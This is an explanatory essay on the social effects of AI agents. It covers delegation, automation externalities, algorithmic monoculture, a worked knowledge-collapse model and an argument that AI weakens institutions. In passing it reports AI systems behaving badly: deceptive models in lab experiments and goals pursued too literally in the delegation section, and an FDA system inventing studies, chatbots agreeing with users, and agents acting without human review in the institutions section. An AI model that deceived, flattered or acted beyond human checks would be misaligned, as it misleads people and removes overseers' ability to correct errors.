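# What happens to knowledge, institutions and society when AI agents are used at scale

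## What AI agents are and how their use could change a society

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over many steps, adjusting its plan as it goes. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, an email account, a phone line or a program that runs code. Companies sell agents to the public as personal assistants, and businesses use them on customer service lines. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what will happen to a society where many people use them.

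Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to text. On its own, the model keeps no memory between requests and cannot start anything. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop. Software gives the model the goal, a record of events so far and a list of available tools. The model produces an instruction, such as to open a web page. The software carries it out and adds the result to the record, which the model then uses to produce the next instruction. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's Deep Research as the prototype. A search engine finds papers and leaves the reasoning to the user, whereas Deep Research searches the web, evaluates what it finds, searches again and writes a report.

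### One task, with a chatbot and with an agent

Anyone who disputes a bill has to get an itemized list of charges, compare it with the rules, contact the company, and keep arguing until it answers.

Tom's Hardware's *Grieving family uses AI chatbot to cut hospital bill* describes a family who used a chatbot to dispute a hospital bill. The hospital had charged $195,000 for a relative's last four hours of intensive care, with entries as vague as "Cardiology" at $70,000. The family demanded the standard billing codes. Once they arrived, a family member named Rosenberg had the chatbot Claude compare them with the billing rules of Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. Claude flagged that the hospital had billed for a master procedure and again for each of its components, a difference of around $100,000. According to Moneywise, Rosenberg checked the findings against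 a second chatbot and did further research before using AI to write a letter. The family says the bill fell to $33,000, a claim Tom's Hardware did not verify. The chatbot helped with analysis and drafting, but people handled all contact with the hospital.

An agent can also handle contact with a company. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes an agent that phones a company for a paying subscriber, works through the menu, waits on hold and negotiates the bill. It uses a temporary phone number and produces a live transcript. The subscriber gives the order and judges the result, but the steps in between need no human time, which is central to much of the argument about agents.

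### Task autonomy and role autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without instruction or approval from a person. An agent has task autonomy if it can complete an assigned task alone, and role autonomy if it also chooses the tasks. Grok Bot shows task autonomy when it rings an internet provider about a bill as instructed. An agent with full role autonomy would be more like a hired bookkeeper who decides which bills to challenge, which to pay and when to change provider.

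Many products fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents Dots, the company's personal agents, as assistants that find ways to help before the user asks. A dot, in OpenAI's examples, catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. It also notices that a television the user bought has become $300 cheaper and checks the store's price-match policy, but it starts the refund request only once the user approves. The agent picks the task and the person keeps a veto over the step that counts. (This is a company describing its own product, of course, and not a test of how well the product works.)

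The more choices an agent makes for a person, the more the results depend on how well it understands what that person wants. Shahidi and colleagues observe that people often cannot state their preferences fully or consistently, so even an agent that interprets every word correctly works from an incomplete description. The gaps may not matter for one phone call, but they matter more when an agent runs a household's finances for a year. Agents can have large economic effects without role autonomy, because many human jobs involve little of it.

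In late 2026 an ordinary subscriber can have an agent do much of what a person does with a computer and a phone. OpenAI launched Dots for its Pro subscribers in September and extended them on December 2 to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, where they compete with Meta's agent, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) explains that they can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that a companion feature lets US users complete purchases they approve. The cost of computing still limits how much people can use agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave it as a reason for the limited launch, and long calls by Grok Bot use up part of a subscriber's weekly allowance.

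### Delegation, principals and institutions

Delegation means giving someone or something else a task and some authority over how to do it. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. A phone call about a bill may now be between two agents, one whose principal is the customer and one whose principal is the company.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up work. Current products transfer these unevenly. A Grok Bot user, for example, hands over the authority to negotiate but stays legally responsible for the call, including compliance with recording and robocall laws. The paper also lists features of a task that affect how much oversight it needs, including how easily whoever delegated it can verify the result and whether the result can be undone.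 A drafted email is easy to check and discard, but it cannot be taken back once sent.

They connect this to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which whoever does the work may have different motives from the principal, the person they do it for, and may withhold information. They argue that most current AI agents have no such hidden agenda, though they cite laboratory experiments in which models behaved deceptively. More often, the problem is that an agent pursues a badly specified goal too literally.

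*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation more strictly. In its sense, a person delegates when an AI system's recommendation or framing enters a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or reduced thought on the person's part. This can happen with a chatbot as well as an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain needs a doctor, and simply acts on the answer, has delegated in this sense. Rosenberg, who checked Claude's findings twice, did not. Nor does a customer who has an agent make a call and then reads the whole transcript, because the customer hands over the work but still judges the result.

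An institution is a lasting set of roles, rules and shared expectations, such as the courts or science. It differs from a single organization, such as the hospital in the family's dispute. Medical billing is closer to an institution because it has codes, reference prices and a shared understanding of what counts as double charging. The family could win only because these shared standards existed.

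### How sensible choices add up

Megan Roszak, a business founder in San Francisco, told CBS News in *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that an agent had recovered $250 from online returns that Roszak would previously have let go. A choice like this can be sensible for each person and still affect a society in at least four ways that nobody chose.

An externality is an effect on others that whoever causes it has no private reason to consider. A firm that replaces staff with AI keeps the whole saving in wages. The former staff then spend less, and other firms lose most of those sales.

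*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) turns this example into an economic model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten equal firms share a market, and automating one task saves a firm $3 but removes $10 of spending from the market, a loss that all ten share equally. A firm that automates alone gains $2. If all ten automate, each saves $3 but loses $10, leaving it $7 worse off. A firm that held back while the other nine automated would be $9 worse off. Firms that foresee this still automate too much, because in the model that is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. More competition makes the problem worse, and only a tax equal to the loss that each firm ignores reduces automation to the level that is best for all the firms together. This result is theoretical, and its strength depends on how much of their income displaced workers recover elsewhere. Externalities can also be beneficial.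 Shahidi and colleagues expect agents that steer buyers towards better products to give producers clearer signals about what people want, which would benefit other buyers too.

Services become overloaded when agents make them easier to use but their capacity stays fixed. A job seeker whose agent can write a tailored application in a minute has good reason to send fifty. If most job seekers do the same, employers have far more applications to read and a harder time finding the right person.

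Something like this has already begun. Shahidi and colleagues report that many firms receive several times more applications than in previous years. Overload is a kind of externality, since each applicant lengthens the queue for the rest, but it deserves separate treatment because the harm can stay small until the volume passes what the staff can read, and then grow quickly. When applications take little effort to write, a careful letter also no longer shows that the applicant took trouble over it.

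Copies of one model can repeat the same error wherever they are used. If a thousand people with the same odd charge on a bill ask a thousand different advisers, some advisers will get it wrong, but most will not. If they all ask the same model and it misreads the billing code, they may all make the same mistake.

If a thousand people put the same question to independent advisers who are each wrong 5% of the time, about 50 of them get bad advice. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer and is wrong on 5% of questions, the average error rate can be identical, but each error reaches all thousand people at once. A society can absorb scattered mistakes, partly because the people who got it right can correct the others. Researchers call the general risk algorithmic monoculture, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to controlled studies in which generative AI improved individual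 people's work while making it more alike across people. They do not treat the result as inevitable, because it depends on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how much people personalize the models and how often people act on what they read.

Finally, competition can penalize people who do not delegate to AI. A patient who writes an insurance appeal without AI may face an insurer that uses it to process claims. The patient may then have to use an AI tool to have a chance of winning, even if they dislike the arrangement.

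*AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) describes US patients and doctors adopting AI tools to fight claim denials and medical bills, while state governments try to curb insurers' use of AI. If people adopt AI because they would be at a disadvantage without it, widespread use is poor evidence that they welcome it or would choose it if others did not have it.

### What agents could do, what people use them for, and what that has caused

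People arguing about agents often mix up three kinds of claim: what agents could do (capability), what people now have them do (use), and what that use has caused (effects). A claim about effects needs a comparison between what happened with that use and what would have happened without it.

Measures of what AI can do, how much it is used and what effects it has can give very different impressions of the same occupation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared all three in its March 2026 work on labor market impacts. It measured capability using 2023 ratings of whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast, which gave 94% for computer and mathematical occupations. It measured use by counting the tasks that people brought to Claude often enough at work, with full weight for automated use and half weight for use that assisted a person, which gave 33%. To measure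 effects, it compared unemployment among the most exposed workers with unemployment among workers whose tasks hardly appeared in Claude's data. It found no systematic increase in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers.

These numbers are consistent with one another. The 2023 ratings predate today's agents, and the usage figure covers one company's products, so both probably run low as measures of AI in general. The gap between them also reflects barriers to adoption, among which Anthropic lists legal constraints, software requirements and human checking. For example, the raters judged that a language model could speed up authorizing drug refills, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. The 94% figure alone doesn't imply mass unemployment, because people may not use AI for every task it could speed up, and using it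 may not eliminate jobs. Flat unemployment doesn't show that agents are harmless either, since their use may grow.

There is even less evidence about delegation in the strict sense. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that most studies measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe whether people rely on AI in important decisions.

### Five views

One view is that agents will deplete shared knowledge, because people who get good answers to their own problems stop doing the learning that benefits everyone else. Another is that AI weakens institutions such as courts and universities by replacing the human judgment they depend on. Those who fear gradual disempowerment expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work and decisions that used to require their participation. More hopeful scholars expect agents to lower transaction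 costs (the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing a deal), making bargaining and representation available to people who now go without. Others expect society to change much more slowly than the technology, because the pace will depend on how fast people and organizations change.

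## The view that agents will deplete shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns the worry about shared knowledge into a mathematical model, in which accurate agents can eventually leave a community with no useful general knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that the model shows only that this could happen under certain conditions. Summaries on social media soon overstated the result, claiming that a Nobel laureate (Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 economics prize) had proved that AI will destroy human knowledge.

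*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2025) had already used the term "knowledge collapse" for a different concern, the tendency of language models to produce answers near the center of what they learned from, which could narrow what people know. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) studied what happens when AI gets worse because developers train it on the output of earlier AI. Using AI can then make sense for each person and still leave everyone worse off. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, the agents stay as accurate as ever, and the damage comes from people learning less.

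### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to a whole community, while context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, is useful for one person's case. A doctor needs both, because a list of symptoms is of little use to someone who doesn't know what causes them.

People often gain general knowledge while solving their own specific problems. A doctor who diagnoses a difficult case may also learn a little about the disease that could help other doctors, but the doctor is paid only for the diagnosis. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer gets a working system, while a clear public explanation of the fix would mostly help strangers. The contribution to general knowledge is therefore a beneficial externality, so even before agents arrive, people put less effort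 into learning than would be best for the community.

When an agent diagnoses the patient or fixes the bug, people lose their main private reason to work the problem out themselves. They then also stop producing the shared knowledge that was a by-product of that effort, although nobody decided to stop contributing.

### How much effort people choose

Each person in the model makes two predictions, one about the world in general and one about their own case. A prediction succeeds if it is within a fixed distance of the truth. A person gains nothing from getting only their own case right, and gains the most from getting both right.

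The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's likely error. Higher precision means smaller errors. People choose the amount of effort at which a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

ΔX · G(X) · λI · g(σ⁻² + λI·e + τA) = e^(α−1)

The left side is the benefit of a little more effort and the right side is its cost.

- e is the effort a person puts into learning about their own case.
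- X is the community's stock of general knowledge, measured as precision.
- G(X) is the chance that a prediction with precision X succeeds.
- g is the slope of G, or how much a little more precision raises the chance of success. It shrinks as precision grows.
- ΔX is the extra payoff from getting both predictions right, beyond what each earns alone. (The X here is only a label.)
- λI is how much context-specific precision a unit of effort produces.
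- σ⁻² is what people know about their own case before making any effort.
- τA is the accuracy of the agent's advice, also measured as precision.
- α sets how quickly effort becomes more costly. The total cost is e^α/α.

General knowledge raises effort because G(X) multiplies the whole benefit. Someone who is likely to get the general part right has more to gain from getting their own case right. For example, people gain more from learning about their own investment needs if they understand what stocks and bonds are.

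People make less effort when the agent is more accurate because, inside g, its accuracy is added to what they already know and what they find out. Once the agent has supplied most of the precision a person needs, learning a bit more hardly changes their chance of success, so they are better off that day if they stop studying.

### How the stock of knowledge changes

The second equation gives the stock that one generation leaves to the next:

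1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·E(t)) + Σ²

X(t) is the stock that generation t inherits. E(t) is the total effort of everyone in a community that shares its knowledge, and λG is how much general precision each unit of that effort adds. Σ² is how much the world changes between generations. Learning first adds to the inherited stock, and change then makes some of it obsolete, as when a new disease appears or banks invent a new kind of investment.

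This equation doesn't include the agent's accuracy, so in the basic model agents affect general knowledge only through the effort people make. The stock shrinks because the world changes and too few people learn how it has changed, not because people forget. If Σ² were zero, the stock could never fall, however little effort people made, which suggests that the danger is greatest in fields where the facts keep changing.

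### An example with numbers

Suppose α is 1.2, and ΔX, λI and σ⁻² are all 1. Let λG times the size of the community be 5,000, and let Σ² be 0.1. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from data. Acemoglu and colleagues do not say how many years a generation in the model lasts.

Without agents, a community that starts with a high stock settles at about 4.39. At that level, G(X) is 0.964 and g is 0.242, and their product is 0.233. Because α − 1 is 0.2, the effort people choose is the fifth power of 0.233, or about 0.00069. Multiplying by 5,000 gives a contribution of 3.44, which raises the stock from 4.39 to 7.83. One divided by 7.83 is 0.128. Adding 0.1 for the changing world gives 0.228, and one divided by 0.228 is 4.39 again.

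If everyone has an agent with an accuracy of 0.2, the slope g falls by 17%, to 0.200. Effort depends on the fifth power of g, so it falls by about 60% at first. The lower effort reduces the stock, which makes effort even less worthwhile, and people end up making about a quarter of the effort they used to.

| Agent accuracy (τA) | Long-run stock (X) | General part right | Own case right | Both right |
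|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.39 | 96% | 68% | 65.8% |
| 0.08 | 3.65 | 94% | 70% | 66.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.58 | 89% | 73% | 64.8% |
| 1 | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 | 84% | falls towards 0 |

The harm appears only after several generations. If agents with an accuracy of 1 arrive when the stock of knowledge is 4.39, the first generation to use them gets both predictions right 81% of the time, up from 66%. Each later generation inherits less knowledge. The fifth still does slightly better than it would have without agents, at 67%, but the sixth does worse, at 65%, and the decline continues. Each generation is right to use the agent, given what it inherited. Comparing users with non-users at any point would show that agents help, because both groups draw on the same shrinking stock.

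### Tipping points

A steady state is a stock of general knowledge that stays the same from one generation to the next, like 4.39 in the example. Zero is always a steady state too, because without general knowledge, context-specific knowledge brings no benefit, so nobody makes an effort and the stock stays at zero.

Whether a community can slide into that state depends on the elasticity of effort, or how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls. In the model, this elasticity is 1/(α − 1), which is 5 in the example. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the return makes people cut their effort by about a third.

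The cutoff comes from what happens when very little knowledge is left. If a tiny stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to 25% of its earlier level. With an elasticity of 5, the effort people choose falls to about 18%, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity below 4, people still put in more effort than is needed to maintain the stock, so it recovers.

When effort is elastic enough for a trap and agents are not too accurate, there is also a middle steady state, which is a tipping point. Communities that start above it end up at the high stock, and those that start below it fall to zero. In the example, the tipping point is about 0.006 without agents and about 0.04 with agents whose accuracy is 0.2. More accurate agents thus raise the tipping point as well as lowering the stock.

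The high steady state and the tipping point meet when accuracy reaches about 0.39. The stock is then roughly 0.6, and any further improvement in the agents sends it to zero from every starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues call this complete collapse. A small technical advance could therefore eliminate the shared knowledge of a community that had so far seen only gradual erosion, although the fall would be slow. In the example with an accuracy of 1, the stock takes about nine generations to fall below 1.

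If effort is less elastic than the critical value, there is no trap. Better agents still reduce general knowledge, but smoothly, and a community that loses some of that knowledge can rebuild it.

### Why moderately accurate agents can be best

More accurate advice helps people with their own cases and erodes the general knowledge they need to use it. The first effect weakens as accuracy rises, because advice that is already good has less room to improve. The second gets stronger, because each further loss of general knowledge hurts more when little is left. Long-run welfare can therefore rise at first and then fall, as it does in the table, where it peaks at an accuracy of about 0.08. (The cost of effort is too small to matter there, so the last column serves as a measure of welfare.)

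This result does not require highly elastic effort. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak whether the elasticity is above or below the critical value, provided people start out knowing a modest amount about their own cases. With inelastic effort, welfare still approaches zero as agents become perfectly accurate, but without a sudden break. Kallel and El Louadi, using their own simplified version of the model, conclude that with inelastic effort the best accuracy is close to the highest that technology allows. In the original model, the best accuracy is always finite, but nobody has the numbers needed to determine whether real agents would ever exceed it.

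Even the ideal accuracy may bring little benefit, and for some parameters it is best to have no agent at all. In the example, the ideal agent raises the success rate by less than half a percentage point over having none, whereas an accuracy above 0.39 eventually leads to total loss. The case for caution rests much more on the size of that possible loss than on the benefits of finding the ideal accuracy.

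### Less precise advice or better pooling

The first remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues consider is for a regulator to make agents' advice less precise by adding random noise, so that people have a reason to keep learning. The best policy of this kind may need two phases. Agents would first stop giving personal advice until people had rebuilt the stock of shared knowledge above the tipping point, and would then resume with a permanent cap on accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research center that published the paper, describes both phases as generally necessary, but in the paper itself a community whose stock is already high enough can skip the first. If the stock has fallen below the tipping point that exists without agents, this policy cannot prevent collapse.

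The cap might have to be severe enough to make an agent close to useless for any one decision. To lower an agent's accuracy from 1 to 0.08 in the example, the regulator would have to add noise with a variance more than eleven times that of the agent's own errors.

The argument for a moratorium also depends on how one weighs welfare over time. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so no temporary period has any weight. This leaves out both the five generations in the example that benefit from accurate agents and the people who would have to manage without agents while the stock of knowledge recovered. A policymaker who gave more weight to people alive now could accept the whole model and still reject the moratorium.

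Kallel and El Louadi object that the remedy is politically infeasible. No company wants to make its own product worse, a country that acted alone would put its companies at a disadvantage, and governments would struggle to define accuracy, let alone verify it abroad. They think limits could work within particular professions, several of which already regulate how people give advice. As a lighter measure, they suggest usage warnings like those on medicines.

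The other remedy is for people to share more of what they learn. The Stone Center's examples include public forums, professional networks and open repositories. In the model, sharing more always raises welfare, because a larger shared stock of knowledge improves decisions directly and gives people more reason to learn. It also raises the accuracy that agents can reach before knowledge collapses.

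Pooling also does better than a cap in the example. When agents have an accuracy of 0.2, capping it at 0.08 raises the long-run success rate from 64.8% to 66.2%. Without a cap, doubling what each unit of effort adds to the shared stock, from 5,000 to 10,000, raises the success rate to about 69% and the collapse threshold from 0.39 to about 0.56. But pooling has diminishing returns. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in size raises the threshold by about the same amount, so pooling alone may not keep up with agents that improve quickly.

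*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a different model to study AI that collects people's beliefs and feeds them back. In this model, AI that updates too quickly cannot be relied on to improve learning, and replacing several specialized systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. The second result counts against relying on one AI system to pool people's knowledge.

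In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer accepts the basic mechanism but argues that the model leaves out part of the problem, which is that markets already reward private predictions far more than checking, replication and public reasoning. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and communities of validators to do that work. If Fetzer is right, better pooling of knowledge will need public money or new rules, because the companies that profit from personal advice have little reason to pay for it.

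### If AI adds to general knowledge

The basic model assumes that agents cannot discover anything of general use. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its weakest assumption. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. AI has since also produced new results in mathematics.

Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in an extension on synthetic data, meaning information that AI generates without human learning. They have in mind areas such as games and formal proofs, where a computer can check whether an answer is correct. The extension adds a constant flow of machine-made knowledge to what people contribute, so zero is no longer a steady state. But more accurate agents still lower the stock of knowledge, and the community can still get stuck with very little.

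The effect depends on the size of the flow, which does not have to be large. Without agents, people in the example add 3.44 to the stock in each generation. Agents with an accuracy of 1 would cause complete collapse if machines added nothing. At that accuracy, a machine contribution of 0.1 per generation keeps the stock near 1 and the success rate at about 57%. A contribution of 0.25, about 7% of what people used to add, restores the 66% success rate they had without agents. AI can make up for the loss while adding much less than people did, partly because its advice on individual cases is so much better. Other parameters would give other figures, but Kallel and El Louadi overstate how much AI would have to contribute when they suggest that it must match the human contribution it displaces.

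Their stronger objection is that the machine contribution may grow as agents improve. Acemoglu and colleagues hold it constant while accuracy rises, so better agents almost inevitably lower the stock of general knowledge. When Kallel and El Louadi let the two rise together, general knowledge can increase with accuracy. They add that AI might help people share what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on an unusual case into a publishable report. That would have the same effect as better pooling.

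The prediction that agents will deplete shared knowledge depends mainly on whether AI produces general knowledge in the fields where people stop producing it. Proofs that a computer can check, for example, don't keep knowledge of a new disease up to date. Acemoglu and colleagues expect their basic model to fit best where checking is slow or expensive, as it is in much of medicine, law and business.

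In another extension, the AI that gives personal advice also gets better at pooling what people know. The stock of shared knowledge still vanishes as agents become extremely accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for people's falling effort. Each one-point rise in accuracy would have to multiply the AI's contribution to pooling by about 12 when α is 1.2, but only by about 1.6 when α is 2 and people respond much less sharply. Better pooling can therefore preserve the stock much more easily in fields where effort responds less sharply.

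### If people keep learning anyway

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the trap depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary a great deal between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licenses and reputations to protect and face legal liability, and many take pride in knowing their subject, so they may keep learning even when an agent gives good advice. Acemoglu and colleagues agree about medicine, noting that compulsory years of training set a minimum for how much doctors learn. Medicine, the example they favor, may therefore be one of the less likely fields for a collapse. The trap is more plausible where people learn only to solve the problem in front of them and nobody checks whether they understood it, as when an amateur fixes a computer.

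The trap also depends on how closely the two kinds of learning are linked. A third extension makes the contribution to general knowledge proportional to e^β instead of e. When β is small, a little effort yields nearly as much general knowledge as a lot, and the elasticity needed for a trap rises to 4/β, so it has to exceed 8 if β is 0.5. In the equations β is fixed for everyone, so nobody can decide to study a subject for its own sake or do research for a living. The paper's introduction nonetheless describes this extension as letting people choose the direction of their learning.

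People in the model also live for only one period and are all alike. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out the people who do most to preserve knowledge. Robbins draws on anthropological research on women past childbearing age who use their experience to help their families survive. Senior doctors, teachers and editors similarly pass on what they know. They don't do it to solve their own problems, so an agent that solves those problems gives them no reason to stop. Even a few such people would supply a continuous flow of general knowledge, so zero general knowledge would no longer be a steady state.

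As Robbins notes, this flow works exactly like the constant machine contribution in the equations. It therefore removes the trap at zero without stopping the erosion above it. The flow also might not stay constant, because today's experts learned as beginners by handling ordinary cases. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by the economist Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks interrupts the passing of skills from experts to novices. If agents take over the work that beginners learn from, the supply of experienced people could shrink a generation later.

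### What would count as evidence

Kallel and El Louadi also object that people have feared new ways of thinking since Socrates warned that writing would make students forgetful. The printing press and the internet caused similar alarm, and people adapted each time, often by developing skills that nobody had thought to count before. A model with fixed categories of knowledge cannot include such gains. This history is a reason to doubt confident predictions of decline, but Kallel and El Louadi concede that earlier tools mostly stored and spread what people had worked out, whereas an agent can work things out itself.

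In *To work for us AI must not think for us*, Rodrik considers losing human thought, and the processes that produce the knowledge AI relies on, a greater risk than losing jobs. The evidence so far covers single steps in the argument. It includes falling activity on Wikipedia and the programming forum Stack Overflow, and laboratory studies of people who write with AI. None of it shows that agents have caused a whole community's general knowledge to decline.

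Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI depends on human knowledge, but their model keeps the agent's accuracy fixed. Its advice could therefore stay excellent while people became less and less able to use it well. Kallel and El Louadi predict that agents' advice will deteriorate as general knowledge declines, and they would count steady quality as evidence against the model, but that test would not settle the matter.

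A better test is to compare teams or firms that adopt agents at different times and measure how much their members contribute to public knowledge before and after adoption. A fall in contributions would support the theory, especially in fields where people learn only for practical reasons. Researchers would also need to look at private work, because programmers who leave a public forum may have stopped working problems out for themselves, or they may be doing the same thinking in a company wiki that outsiders can't read.

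## The view that AI weakens institutions by replacing human judgment

People keep and pass on much of their general knowledge through institutions such as courts, universities and the press. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue that AI systems weaken these institutions and will probably destroy them. They revised the article in June 2026 and kept the claim that current AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions".

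They write about AI in general and mention agents only in passing. Their definition of AI covers language models, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated decision systems such as the software that moderates social media. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the article but would add "generative" to its title, because the critique fits current approaches but not every possible kind of AI. The narrower title would exclude some of the article's best examples, the algorithms that help courts decide on bail and sentences.

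### What an institution needs

Hartzog and Silbey see shared norms and values as central to an institution, and a criminal court has all the features they think an institution needs to last. Its purpose is to apply the law justly. It divides the work into roles, so the prosecutor, the jury, the judge and the appeal court each decide some things and leave the rest to others. The judge is accountable, because a defendant knows who passed the sentence and can ask a higher court to review the reasons. This helps make the court legitimate, meaning even people who lose have grounds to accept the result.

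A court also has to adapt. Lawyers argue that an old rule no longer fits, a judge dissents, and years later an appeal court may adopt the dissent. Hartzog and Silbey think people need this disagreement to correct an institution's rules. A machine that delivered the same verdicts faster, with nobody arguing, would therefore take away the means of correcting the rules, even if every verdict were right. Law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, thinks its main strength is that it treats institutions as social processes, whereas most people look only at what institutions produce.

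### Why ordinary use would do the damage

*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) describes Hartzog and Silbey's view that AI usually does this harm while working exactly as intended, rather than through misuse. They reason from affordances, the features of an object that invite some uses and discourage others. A coffee mug invites people to lift it to their mouths. An AI system that gives quick, confident answers invites people to accept them, hand over the task and do without a colleague. A judge who does all this is using the product as its makers intended, so a ban on misuse would not help.

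Hartzog and Silbey consider safeguards, quoting a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to let AI into a bureaucracy only if people stay clearly accountable, staff can verify that it works, and it does not make the bureaucracy less legitimate. Hartzog and Silbey answer that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will weaken such rules. That is plausible, but it makes the damage depend on tight budgets and hurried staff as well as on AI, so an institution with more money or stricter rules might escape it. This reasoning shows only that the damage is likely, though they call it inevitable.

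One of the main examples given for this view is the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. But DOGE's leaders wanted to cut the agencies anyway, so the episode is not evidence of what AI does to an institution whose leaders want to preserve it.

### Losing expertise

On this view, AI erodes expertise gradually. The system looks accurate, so staff let it handle work that takes skill. Managers decide its output is good enough and replace some of the staff. Those who remain get less practice, and experienced staff no longer pass on their know-how to successors.

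Some judges already use AI this way. Joseph Avery (2026), who teaches business law at the University of Miami, writes that in September 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss of the British Court of Appeal described using generative AI to help draft opinions. An experienced judge can tell whether such a draft is sound, but a successor who has only ever approved drafts, and never worked out a ruling from scratch, may not be able to.

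Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI harms an institution whether it is right or wrong. If it is right, staff lose skills, and if it is wrong, they have to find and repair its mistakes. At the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, an AI system called Elsa reportedly invented studies. But the argument leaves out the benefits of using AI. When the AI is right, a court also gets a correct ruling, perhaps months sooner, and is worse off only if the lost skills matter more than that. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the article relies on early work such as a survey in which workers judged their own mental effort.

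They add that AI is limited to past patterns because it learns from existing data, and that institutions relying on it will stop adapting. AI has since produced new results in mathematics, so the general claim is too strong. It is more plausible for courts, where a system trained on twenty years of sentencing decisions will tend to repeat them even if the public now sees the offense differently.

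### Cutting decisions short

Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who gives someone convicted of fraud a much longer sentence than the prosecutor wanted or similar defendants received. The judge explains that an AI system weighed deterrence, rehabilitation and the other aims of punishment, and that its method is reliable but unknowable. The defendant cannot challenge reasoning that nobody can explain, and nobody can tell whether the next defendant would get the same treatment, as equal justice requires. Weighing mitigating factors, such as whether a person takes responsibility, also requires a judgment about the individual that statistics cannot supply.

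In this example, a developer still makes a moral choice, deciding once for every defendant, and out of the court's sight, how much deterrence should count against rehabilitation. Similarly, when an insurer's software selects which medical bills to pay, the patient learns that care now costs more, but not whether there was a good reason.

Not all AI is this opaque. The article itself cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. A published points system, in which each earlier conviction adds a known number of months to the sentence, would be easier to predict than many human judges. If the points were binding, however, a judge could not set them aside as unjust in a particular case, and better software would not answer that part of the objection.

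### Isolating people

Colleagues in an institution need to be able to disagree and still work together, and Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI gives them fewer chances to learn how. A court clerk might ask a chatbot about a point of law instead of a colleague who might have objected or remembered a recent similar case. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so people get less practice at handling disagreement.

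Proponents of this view cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates extra work for whoever receives it. About half of recipients came to see the sender as less creative, capable or reliable, and 42% as less trustworthy. That harm is real, but it comes from careless work, and people might react differently to good AI output.

They extend the argument to society through the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea of social capital, meaning people's social networks and their readiness to help others without expecting an immediate return. They argue that people who spend time with a chatbot for company could have spent that time building such ties.

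This is hard to test, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. A correlation between loneliness and using AI for company therefore wouldn't show which causes the other. Hartzog and Silbey also worry most about whether people can still run a court or a town council together, which is a different question from whether they are lonely.

Their evidence from schools relates more closely to that worry. Hartzog and Silbey cite a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, in which half of students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. But this finding does not show that the students became worse at working with other people.

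### When the system acts as well as advises

Their argument about decisions is much stronger when AI can act. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received an automated warning of American missiles and did not report it to his superiors. The warning was caused by a system error. The system could only issue a warning, so its mistake could have no effect unless a person acted on it. An agent with authority to pass on the warning would have removed Petrov's chance to refuse.

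The same applies to the article's less dramatic case, in which a tax authority's AI finds that someone owes $100,000. If the software only flags the debt, an official can investigate before anything happens. If an agent also sends the notice and places a lien on the person's home, the taxpayer has to undo a harm that an official might have prevented. Requiring an official to approve each step restores the check only if the official examines the case.

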